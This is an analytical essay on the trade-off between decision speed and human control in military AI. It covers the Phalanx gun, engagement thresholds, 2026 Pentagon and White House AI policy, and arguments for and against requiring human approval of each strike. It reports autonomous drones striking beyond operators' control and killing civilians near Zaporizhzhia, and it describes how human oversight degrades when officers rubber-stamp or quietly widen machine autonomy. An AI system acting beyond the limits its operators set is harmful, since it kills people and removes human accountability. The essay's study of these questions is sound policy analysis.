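# Speed and human control in military AI, compared with AI in business

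## What is traded when a machine decides faster than a person can check

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift sensor data, pick out possible targets, recommend courses of action and, in some weapons, to aim and fire. Speed is much of the attraction. Software can compare thousands of radar tracks or images before an analyst has opened one, and a force that acts sooner may strike before its opponent does. But the faster the software runs, the less time people have to notice its mistakes. States have discussed this problem at the United Nations since 2014. Companies face a milder form of it when they let software approve payments.

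Late on 30 January 2024, the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported no injuries or damage. American warships had stopped dozens of earlier attacks with interceptor missiles, which meet their targets eight miles out or more. This missile came within about a mile of the ship, which fell back on its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon, CNN) cites Carl Schuster, a former navy captain, who estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from the hull when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it. The Navy did not explain the close call. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical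 mile of USS Gravely* (2024), the retired captain Jan van Tol suggested that the missile may have come in low over the water, where a ship may detect it late.

A bank screening card payments has less time, because it must approve or refuse each one while the shopper stands at the till. Mastercard sells banks a score for how likely each payment is to be genuine, and the newer version of its software refines that score in under 50 milliseconds, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%*. Mastercard counts 143 billion transactions a year, according to FF News, or about 4,500 every second, which is too many for any staff to read.

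In both cases the software has to act within seconds, but mistakes have different consequences. If the bank refuses an honest customer, the customer is annoyed, phones the bank and tries again. If it pays a thief, somebody absorbs the loss and issues a new card. A gun that fires on a friendly helicopter, or fails to fire on a real missile, can kill people within the same few seconds, and that harm can't be undone.

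### Where the seconds go

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described decision-making as a repeating loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Most military writing calls it the OODA loop, though "decision cycle" is plainer. On the Gravely, observing meant picking up a radar echo, and orienting meant working out what the echo was. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says the Phalanx does this by checking whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its path, and how fast it is moving. The gun then decides by comparing the answers with preset limits, and acts by firing a burst. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun's radar and computer then assess whether the target is destroyed, and the cycle starts again.

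Outside such guns, AI is used mostly early in the cycle. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision-support systems (software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides) mainly in the observe and orient steps, where they turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture. The same systems can then rank options for whoever has to decide, but that person's step still takes about as long as before.

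In an invented example, observing and orienting take 40 seconds each, and deciding and acting take 10 each. The person makes the decision, which takes up a tenth of the 100-second cycle. Software that observes and orients ten times as fast cuts the cycle to 28 seconds, and the person's share rises to more than a third. Even making those two steps instantaneous would save only another eight seconds, so anyone who wants a still faster cycle will start to look at the time the person takes to decide.

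How much that matters depends on the decision window, the time available before a decision comes too late. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said in a CBS broadcast that his crew sees a ballistic missile one to two minutes out and that he has 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Tracking the missile and getting an interceptor to it presumably take up the rest. Quicker tracking would give Smith more time to think, so here speed would increase human control. On the Gravely, the cycle had to fit into the last mile, about six seconds at the speed Schuster estimated. A captain who needed Smith's 9 to 15 seconds would still have been deciding when the missile struck. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes guns of this type as made for "automated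 responses that exceed human reaction times".

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a decision. Decision effectiveness here means how often a decision is both right and made in time to matter. Correctly identifying a missile after it has hit would not count as effective, and neither would firing instantly at the wrong aircraft.

### Two kinds of error

A military system can act against something that is not a threat, which is a wrongful engagement, or fail to act against something that is, which is a miss. Similarly, a bank can decline a legitimate purchase or let fraud through, and it is not obvious which does more harm. Al Pascual of the research firm Javelin estimated in Retail IT Insights (2016) that the value of false declines in the United States was more than 13 times the amount lost to card fraud. That overstates the harm, since many of those shoppers probably paid another way, but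 it shows that a bank can do damage by being too careful.

For any given quality of evidence, reducing one error increases the other. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a threat, *W* the cost of a wrongful engagement and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding back carries an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

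If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold probability for engaging is 50 per cent. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. The result depends on the values of *W* and *M*, which no sensor measures. A bank can estimate them from its accounts, but a navy has to weigh the lives of its sailors against the lives of people in a passing airliner, and many people deny that the two can be put on one scale.

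Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence reduces both, but gathering it takes time. At its simplest, the trade is between speed and evidence. A person's check can add evidence that the machine did not use, but it takes seconds that may not be available.

Designers can also limit wrongful engagements by narrowing what the machine may shoot at. The Phalanx engages only objects heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. At sea it may also fire on fast attack boats. The Centurion, a land-based gun of the same class, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

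### In, on and out of the loop

Human control here means a person's real ability to understand, direct and stop a system, and to answer for what it does. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the standard version of the usual shorthand, which describes the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, it runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once it is running.

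When a decision-support system proposes targets to an officer, a human is in the loop, because nothing happens until the officer approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the same is true of a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target a person has picked. When a Phalanx runs in automatic mode, a human is on the loop, because a commander switches it on and an operator can break off the attack. People have the least control over a weapon that searches an area with no link back to its operator and attacks whatever fits its target description.

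The term "autonomous weapon" covers more than one of these positions, because it means a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the US definition, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A Phalanx on automatic is therefore an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

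The labels also don't measure how much control a person has. An operator watching a Phalanx can veto its fire, but with six seconds to go, a veto gives little more control than having to approve the shot would. People exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide to switch the gun on, set its speed limits and, in air-defence systems generally, load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the system holds fire where they are. Similarly, nobody at the bank is in the loop for a single payment, but people write the rules. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a tool with which customers can make more than 450 rule changes a week. A toaster and a land mine both work with the human out of the loop, and Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one has named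 the task.

### Automatic defences before modern AI

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The US Navy installed its first Phalanx in 1980. By 2017, SIPRI had counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. A narrower count by Scharre and Horowitz in 2015 included only defences with a supervised autonomous mode for attacks too fast for a person to respond to, and found them in at least 30 countries.

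Many of these systems let the crew choose between two modes. In one, an operator must approve each launch. In the other, the system fires by itself within set limits, under human supervision. SIPRI assumes that last-ditch guns normally run in the supervised mode, though it warns that information on actual practice is scarce. On ships with the larger Aegis combat system, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Long before anyone trained a neural network to recognise a tank, navies had settled on letting the machine fire when time is very short and the target is hard to mistake.

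The principle has hardly changed since the Mark 56. Modern AI mostly widens the range of things a machine can pick out. Wood and colleagues describe models that recognise soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live video, and others that search intercepted calls and social-media posts. Very little except a weapon flies straight at a warship at 600 miles an hour just above the waves, but a man with a rifle in a village may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and tracking his movements will not settle which he is.

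### When speed and control do not conflict

Many military decisions do not have to be made quickly. A staff planning a strike on a fixed building may have days, and software that finds the building in a minute instead of a week does not reduce the time an officer has to review the strike. Speed and human control conflict again if commanders use the saved time on more targets and leave the reviewer less time for each, but the software does not require them to do so.

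Automation can also make a person a better supervisor. Kahn (2025) gives examples from flying in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Early pilots had to work the controls continuously to keep an aircraft steady. Hydraulics and then the autopilot took over that work, which left pilots to oversee the flight. F/A-18 pilots on American carriers keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay "out of the loop" but "closely monitor the catapult sequence", so in the terms defined above the pilot is on the loop.

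The carrier example is good evidence that more human input does not always mean more safety, but it only partly applies to weapons. A launch is the same narrow task every time, nobody is trying to fool the flight computer, and the pilot and the Navy want the same result. Kahn herself warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and a supervisor with little to do may be especially prone to it.

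### What the law of war requires of an attacker

Three rules govern attacks in war, as set out in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under *distinction*, an attacker may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, 2012). Under *precautions in attack*, the attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

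What is "feasible" under the law depends on the decision window, since a staff with two days can verify far more than a gun crew with six seconds. A machine can also help more with some rules than with others. Verifying a target is partly a matter of recognition, which software may do well. Proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, which is a valuation, like *W* and *M* above. A building in a city can raise all of these difficulties, while a missile over open water raises few.

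### Three views of how much to hand over

One view is that armed forces should field AI at the pace of the commercial market and treat delay as the greater danger. This view has strong backing in the Pentagon. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials in charge want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and say the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. Their milestones cover guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, but not who approves the firing of weapons.

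Others want a human decision on every use of force. They often ask for meaningful human control, meaning more than a formal sign-off. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. At talks in Geneva that ended in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

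The remaining view would require stricter human control for some tasks than for others. American policy already works roughly this way, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) stresses that it does not require a human in the loop. Three members of the House of Representatives introduced a stricter bill in July 2026. It would require human oversight or approval for every intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, but *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) notes an exemption for missile defence, the problem the Gravely faced.

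Some of the disagreement is moral, but much of it concerns factual questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether the side that decides faster wins or only makes its mistakes sooner. Another is whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds has any control over the decision. AI models that do well in an office may fail against an enemy who jams, hides and deceives, and what businesses have learned from delegating decisions may not apply when an error kills. If one state removes people from these decisions, its rivals may have to follow, or they may have more choice than advocates of speed suggest.

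## The case for fielding military AI at commercial speed

People who want armed forces to adopt AI as fast as companies do argue first that waiting is harmful. A force that tests a new tool for another year keeps using the old one, which also makes mistakes, and learns nothing about how the new one behaves in the field. If a rival spends that year fielding its own version and fixing what breaks, the cautious force falls further behind each month.

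### The January 2026 strategy memo

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made this view official in a strategy memo on 9 January. In it, Hegseth tells commanders and senior officials to build an "AI-first" force. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

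He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what its makers and users want, so he probably means that the Pentagon should field models before it is sure how they will behave, though he could also mean agreement among the Pentagon's own offices. He puts no figure on either risk. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, the speech that launched the strategy, gives a better idea of the delays he has in mind: weapons that arrive years late at ten times the proper cost, and three decades to turn a discovery into a weapon.

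His reasoning is strongest when applied to one month at a time. An extra month of testing reduces the harm a system's faults would cause, but it also gives up a month of the system's advantage. The delay is worthwhile only while the harm prevented is greater than the advantage lost. In a close race the lost advantage is large, and if early tests find the worst faults, each later month of testing prevents less harm than the one before.

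In the memo, Hegseth orders that the latest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by an act of Congress. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly its leading projects deploy and operate, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the figures for use and effect. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

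The effect on testing is less clear. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" to security approvals, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. That could mean getting systems through their tests sooner or fielding them with fewer tests. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of the speech, is just as ambiguous when it says that barriers to testing now count as "operational risks". The board's waiver power would allow either approach, except where Congress has required a test by law.

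### What the Pentagon borrows from business

In the SpaceX speech, Hegseth credited Elon Musk, the company's head, with the new approach: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell". Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" follow the same approach. Each has one accountable leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to show a first result.

Several other measures copy the software industry. The memo describes how competition among small teams, judged on open measures of results, drives commercial AI, and Hegseth wants the same inside the Pentagon. Troops are to try new tools in the field and send back comments within days, much as software firms release early versions and fix them in response to users' complaints. Program managers must buy systems with replaceable parts, so that another supplier can improve one part without the original contractor's help. The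 30-day rule narrows the gap between soldiers and ordinary customers, who can often use a new model the day it is released.

The waiver board has a weaker commercial parallel, because Musk's companies can drop their own internal requirements but not a regulator's, while the Pentagon writes many of the safety rules that bind it. Military usage also measures something different from commercial sales. Sales show what customers chose to pay for, but a unit that may lose money for leaving AI out of an exercise has a reason to use it whether or not it helps.

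By mid-2026 the Pentagon was bringing in commercial models on a large scale. A month before Hegseth's speech, it had opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers them to about three million military and civilian staff. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

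On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden-era memorandum. Under *adoption*, one of its four "pillars", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under *adaptation*, they must start from commercial or open-source technology and build their own only where that is inadequate. Under *accountability*, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

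The memorandum differs most from Hegseth's in its remaining pillar, *assurance*, which requires rigorous testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also bars any company from disabling or altering a system without the government's knowledge and approval, a rule shaped by the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This standard does not require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it, so having a person on the loop could be enough.

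Readers disagree about what the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, sees speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The memorandum gives some support to both readings because it requires speed and assurance without settling which takes priority when an agency cannot achieve both by the deadline.

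Agencies had until 3 September to write the main policies, including an update to Directive 3000.09, and until 3 October to revise their procurement and propose standard testing methods. Some of that work is classified. No new weapons directive seems to have been publicly announced by early December.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's next step was to create the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the lesson he draws from Ukraine, that no single type of drone wins a war and a force needs a system built to adapt. He proposes to link the people who fight with the engineers and entrepreneurs who supply them, and to move money and purchasing decisions closer to front-line units. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. Its chief executive, Owen West,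 is a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL.

The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November records approval of its mission to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces at scale, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command also needs authority from Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes a provision in the Senate committee's defence bill that would let the Pentagon create one. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money is to come from a separate budget bill, whose passage was in doubt in late October.

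Unlike these documents, three essays by writers outside the Pentagon's leadership argue at length for taking people out of decisions, each on different grounds.

### A person who decides sets the pace of the cycle

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the argument from speed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can shrink observing and orienting almost to nothing, but it cannot do the same to a person's deciding.
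2. A cycle in which a person decides therefore cannot run faster than that person.
3. An adversary may let its machines complete the whole cycle.
4. In some contests, the difference in speed settles the outcome.
5. In those contests, a force that keeps a person at the deciding step is likely to lose.

The second step is that if the person takes up a share *h* of the original cycle, speeding up everything else can make the cycle at most 1/*h* times as fast, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In the invented 100-second cycle used earlier, the person took 10 seconds, so no software could make that cycle more than ten times as fast, while a rival with no person in the cycle would not face this limit.

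The fourth step of the argument concerns computer security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. AI tools can now both find flaws and propose repairs, but if a repair waits a day for human review, an attacker may already be inside the network.

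The author starts with computer networks because a mistake there compromises a system and seldom kills anyone directly. The argument covers one class of very fast decisions and is expressly "not a blanket case for autonomy". The author wants people to keep making most other decisions, including those in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel. Lethal decisions are harder, in the author's view, and are no reason to "rush to full autonomy". Rules should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that spread.

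### People may make a fast system worse

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, wrote *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024) more than a year before Hegseth's strategy. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women must wrap every chocolate that passes on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide chocolates in their mouths, hats and blouses. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

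Hill and Gerras use the scene against a common belief about AI in war. People are good at some things and machines at others, the reasoning goes, so the two together must outperform either alone. They reply that this can fail even if people do have special strengths, because the setting may prevent people from using them:

1. Fighting at machine speed will send officers more decisions than they can consider, at a pace they do not control.
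2. Officers who cannot keep up will improvise.
3. In a tightly connected system, improvisation in one place causes unexpected failures elsewhere.
4. A person placed inside such a system may therefore make it work worse.

They expect officers to improvise in three ways. Some may approve recommendations in bundles without looking at each one, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop, whatever the official description. Others may defer to the machine. Still others may change the system's settings without permission, for instance by marking urgent decisions as routine or letting the software handle more decisions alone. Such changes are especially hard to detect because the backlog shrinks and the system appears to be working.

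The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Hill and Gerras rely on the psychology of people whose actions conflict with their beliefs, a theory of accidents in complex systems, and reported remarks by Israeli officers who used target-selection software. They also cite a hiring experiment in which Shane Schweitzer and colleagues found that people judged job applicants less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If officers see machine-selected targets the same way, adding a person to the decision may bring less compassion than hoped. But nobody in the experiment was choosing whom to attack. Hill and Gerras concede that armies may learn the answer only through painful experience in war.

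Their argument also depends heavily on its first premise, which leaves the officer no way to slow the belt. The Cipher Brief article shares the worry about empty approval, but argues that commanders can sometimes slow the system or narrow its task until a person has time for a real review. Where they cannot, it argues that they should admit the machine is deciding and design the safeguards around that fact.

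### Rules set in advance may hold up better than intuition

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, is less concerned with speed than with consistency. In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who know only that a reported threat involves a white van. When one appears, they have to judge it from its movements, its timing and what is normal for the area. His argument has four steps:

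1. Any way of choosing targets must balance missed threats against harm to the innocent, and no method eliminates both.
2. That balance belongs to doctrine, law and political leadership, so it should not vary with whoever happens to be on duty.
3. Under extreme time pressure, an operator with no more information than the system will apply the balance less consistently than a well-designed system does.
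4. People should therefore exercise their main control when they design the system, and should not rely on last-second overrides of single decisions.

Leaders set *W* and *M*, which measure how bad a wrongful engagement and a miss are, and the machine applies the resulting threshold every time. If leaders rate the two errors as equally bad, a frightened soldier who fires on a 20 per cent chance of a threat departs from their judgement, acting as if a miss were four times as bad as a wrongful engagement. Nobody with authority chose that ratio, and the next soldier may apply a different one.

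Santoro answers the usual objection that war is too varied for rules written in advance. He argues that if soldiers follow real cues, designers can in principle build those cues into a model. If a situation is too strange for a model with extensive data, he adds, a tired soldier may not read it any better. His argument holds only under the condition in his third step, because a soldier who recognises the driver has information that the system lacks.

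Santoro would keep human operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of attacks that drifts from what its designers expected, and to step in when that happens. Responsibility would extend to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders, and the military's existing distinctions between honest mistake, negligence and intent would still apply. He also expects trust to come from evidence that the system makes the right trade-offs, so someone has to test it first.

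### Adopting quickly is not the same as deciding quickly

One objection to the January memo is that it treats two kinds of speed as one. Adoption speed is how quickly a new tool reaches its users, and decision speed is how quickly a force acts on what it observes. Hegseth groups the two when he calls "cycle time and adoption rates" decisive variables, and his slogan that speed wins covers both.

The objection is correct, because the speed of adoption and the speed of firing decisions can change independently. Giving a clerk a new chatbot within 30 days of its release is fast adoption, but it doesn't speed up any decision to fire a weapon. The Phalanx was making such decisions in seconds decades before the memo.

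Most of the memo's orders concern adoption: the 30-day rule, the waiver board, the usage figures and the budget review of exercises. The clearest exceptions are the measure of how fast projects operate and a project called Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. NSPM-11 and the Autonomous Warfare Command are also mainly about adoption.

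The three arguments for delegation therefore support the memo less than they might appear to. They concern who should decide, and two of them would slow adoption. Santoro's rules deserve trust only after testing. According to the Cipher Brief article, most of the autonomous systems now being fielded or considered lack the necessary evidence, and a rival's speed does not justify skipping it. A new model every month makes that evidence harder to gather, because good results from one version do not guarantee good results from the next.

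The distinction also changes what the Pentagon should measure. A targeting tool could reach troops quickly, run fast and be used heavily, yet often be wrong. Measuring decision effectiveness would reveal the problem, because fast mistakes do not count towards it. The planned measure of "mission impact" could also reveal it if the Chief Digital and AI Office counts wrongful engagements and misses, but the memo does not specify what the measure will include.

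Hegseth's supporters can fairly answer that adopting AI quickly and letting it act quickly sometimes depend on each other. A defender whose network is attacked within a day of a flaw's disclosure may need both the newest tools and permission for them to act alone. Fast adoption can also strengthen human control, for example when a crew reports that its software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers and gets a fix that week. The case for fast adoption still largely holds when the two are considered separately, because a commander could accept the 30-day rule in full and still require an officer to approve every strike.

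## The case for a human decision on every use of force

No treaty requires commanders to have a person decide on each use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the UN Secretary-General, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many governments want a treaty that would require this for at least some weapons. Few of them want the rule to cover literally every use of force, and they disagree about what to ban.

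### What each would ban

The broadest demand is a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, which about 30 countries support. Stop Killer Robots started close to that position. When it launched in April 2013, it aimed to stop armed forces from taking humans "out of the loop", according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. In a 2018 statement to delegates in Geneva, it called for meaningful human control over target selection and "over individual attacks" (Human Rights Watch, 2018).

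The Stop Killer Robots campaign now asks for a mixture of bans and regulation. Its *Our policies* proposes banning weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose running time or area of operation nobody can limit, and any autonomous weapon that targets people, even if a human controls it. It proposes rules for other autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes similar limits. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and it expects many that use machine learning to fail that test. It would also ban weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit how long these weapons run,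 how far they range and how many times they strike. As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. The rules would still allow a weapon to destroy a tank without a person approving each strike.

Civilian industry accepts comparable limits. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, predictability and where the machine may operate. But nobody approves each movement of an autopilot, so the comparison supports limits on the machine more than it supports a human decision on every action.

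Many governments have endorsed vaguer language. In 2022, 70 states stressed the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", which leaves each state free to decide what is appropriate. In a joint appeal that the ICRC published on 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban. States were to decide at a conference in Geneva that November whether to start negotiating, and Guterres and Spoljaric hoped they would.

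By some accounts, armed forces had already crossed that line. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, after AI identified the targets. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), Russian drones flying beyond their operators' control attacked Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Their makers had trained them to find fuel canisters. One strayed from its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all.

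### The legal argument: someone must judge this attack

The ICRC starts from the fact that the law of war's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, so a person has to judge whether the attack is lawful. Someone who aims a guided bomb knows what it is meant to hit, but someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as starting at activation, when the user must assess every strike the weapon might make over its whole area and running time, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

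Facts on a battlefield change quickly. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they are using it, and a similar truck may be carrying a family away from the fighting. The law protects soldiers as soon as they surrender, but in sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it.

Proportionality is harder still, because both the expected harm and the military advantage can change. The harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the advantage depends on how the battle is going. Destroying a radar may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid but very little once the aircraft have returned.

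An attacker must take precautions right up to the strike, including doing everything feasible to cancel it if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. The ICRC adds that an attacker using a weapon that fires too fast for anyone to intervene is not excused from precautions that a slower weapon would have allowed. If using the slower weapon is feasible, the law may require it.

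A simple calculation shows why limits on time and area matter. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is

*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

If one vehicle enters an area every ten hours on average, a commander who has just checked the area and found it empty can be about 90 per cent sure that it is still empty after one hour, but only 37 per cent sure after ten. If doubling the area doubles the traffic, those figures fall to 82 and 14 per cent. The commander's first judgement is therefore more likely to remain correct while a missile-defence gun runs for minutes over open sea than while a drone searches a province for a day.

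This reasoning supports tight limits on autonomous weapons, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot. The ICRC itself accepts that a commander can make the necessary judgement at activation if the weapon and its surroundings are predictable enough. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement.

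The legal argument also depends partly on what machines can recognise. Heller (2023) objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and often wrong. Machines might come to comply with the law better than they do. The think tank CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that any ban based on the technology of the day would weaken as the technology improved. The ICRC replies that judgements about intent and surrender cannot be turned into formulas. That assumption may have been safer when weapons matched radar signatures than it is now that AI models interpret images and language. But better recognition would not remove the user's legal duty, because a commander would still need good grounds for predicting what the weapon will do.

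The Zaporizhzhia strike supports the argument but also shows its limits. A fuel canister is a civilian object unless it is serving a military purpose, and Moffett thinks that treating every canister as a target was probably a war crime. The ICRC's rules would have forbidden the mission. A flight error apparently caused the deaths, so a person who had only checked the target list might not have prevented them, though someone watching the flight over a working link might have.

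### The accountability argument: someone must answer for a death

A soldier who murders a prisoner can go to prison, but nobody can punish a drone. Philosophers and lawyers call the resulting problem the *responsibility gap*. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a death only if they intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. A weapon that learns may kill someone whom its programmer, buyer and commander did not mean to kill, in a way none of them could foresee.
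3. It would then be unfair to blame any of them, and the machine cannot bear blame.
4. So nobody answers for the death.

Guterres and Spoljaric fear that accountability will become "increasingly elusive". The usual reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they cannot steer. An artillery officer cannot control a shell in flight but is responsible for where and when the battery fired. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombing, that have moved soldiers further from the harm they do. It argues that any gap in accountability results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than from the technology itself.

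The reply is persuasive about blame in general. A commander who releases a weapon without being able to foresee what it will do can be held responsible for that choice. This is close to the ICRC's argument for banning unpredictable weapons.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who relied in good faith on a weapon that had passed its tests may have had neither. For this reason, Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that reach beyond individual intent. Honest mistakes by soldiers can also go unpunished, so the problem may not be new to AI. Bo, a legal scholar replying to Heller, rejects the assumption that war must always have such gaps in accountability, whether or not a machine made the mistake.

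Requiring a person's approval does not by itself ensure accountability. An officer who has no time to examine a recommendation may take the blame for a choice the software effectively made. Keating (2026) warns in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that having a human in the loop does not remove the dangers. A state that wants accountability would also have to keep records, investigate deaths and hold the people who bought and tested the weapon responsible.

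### A platoon leader's mistake in 2009

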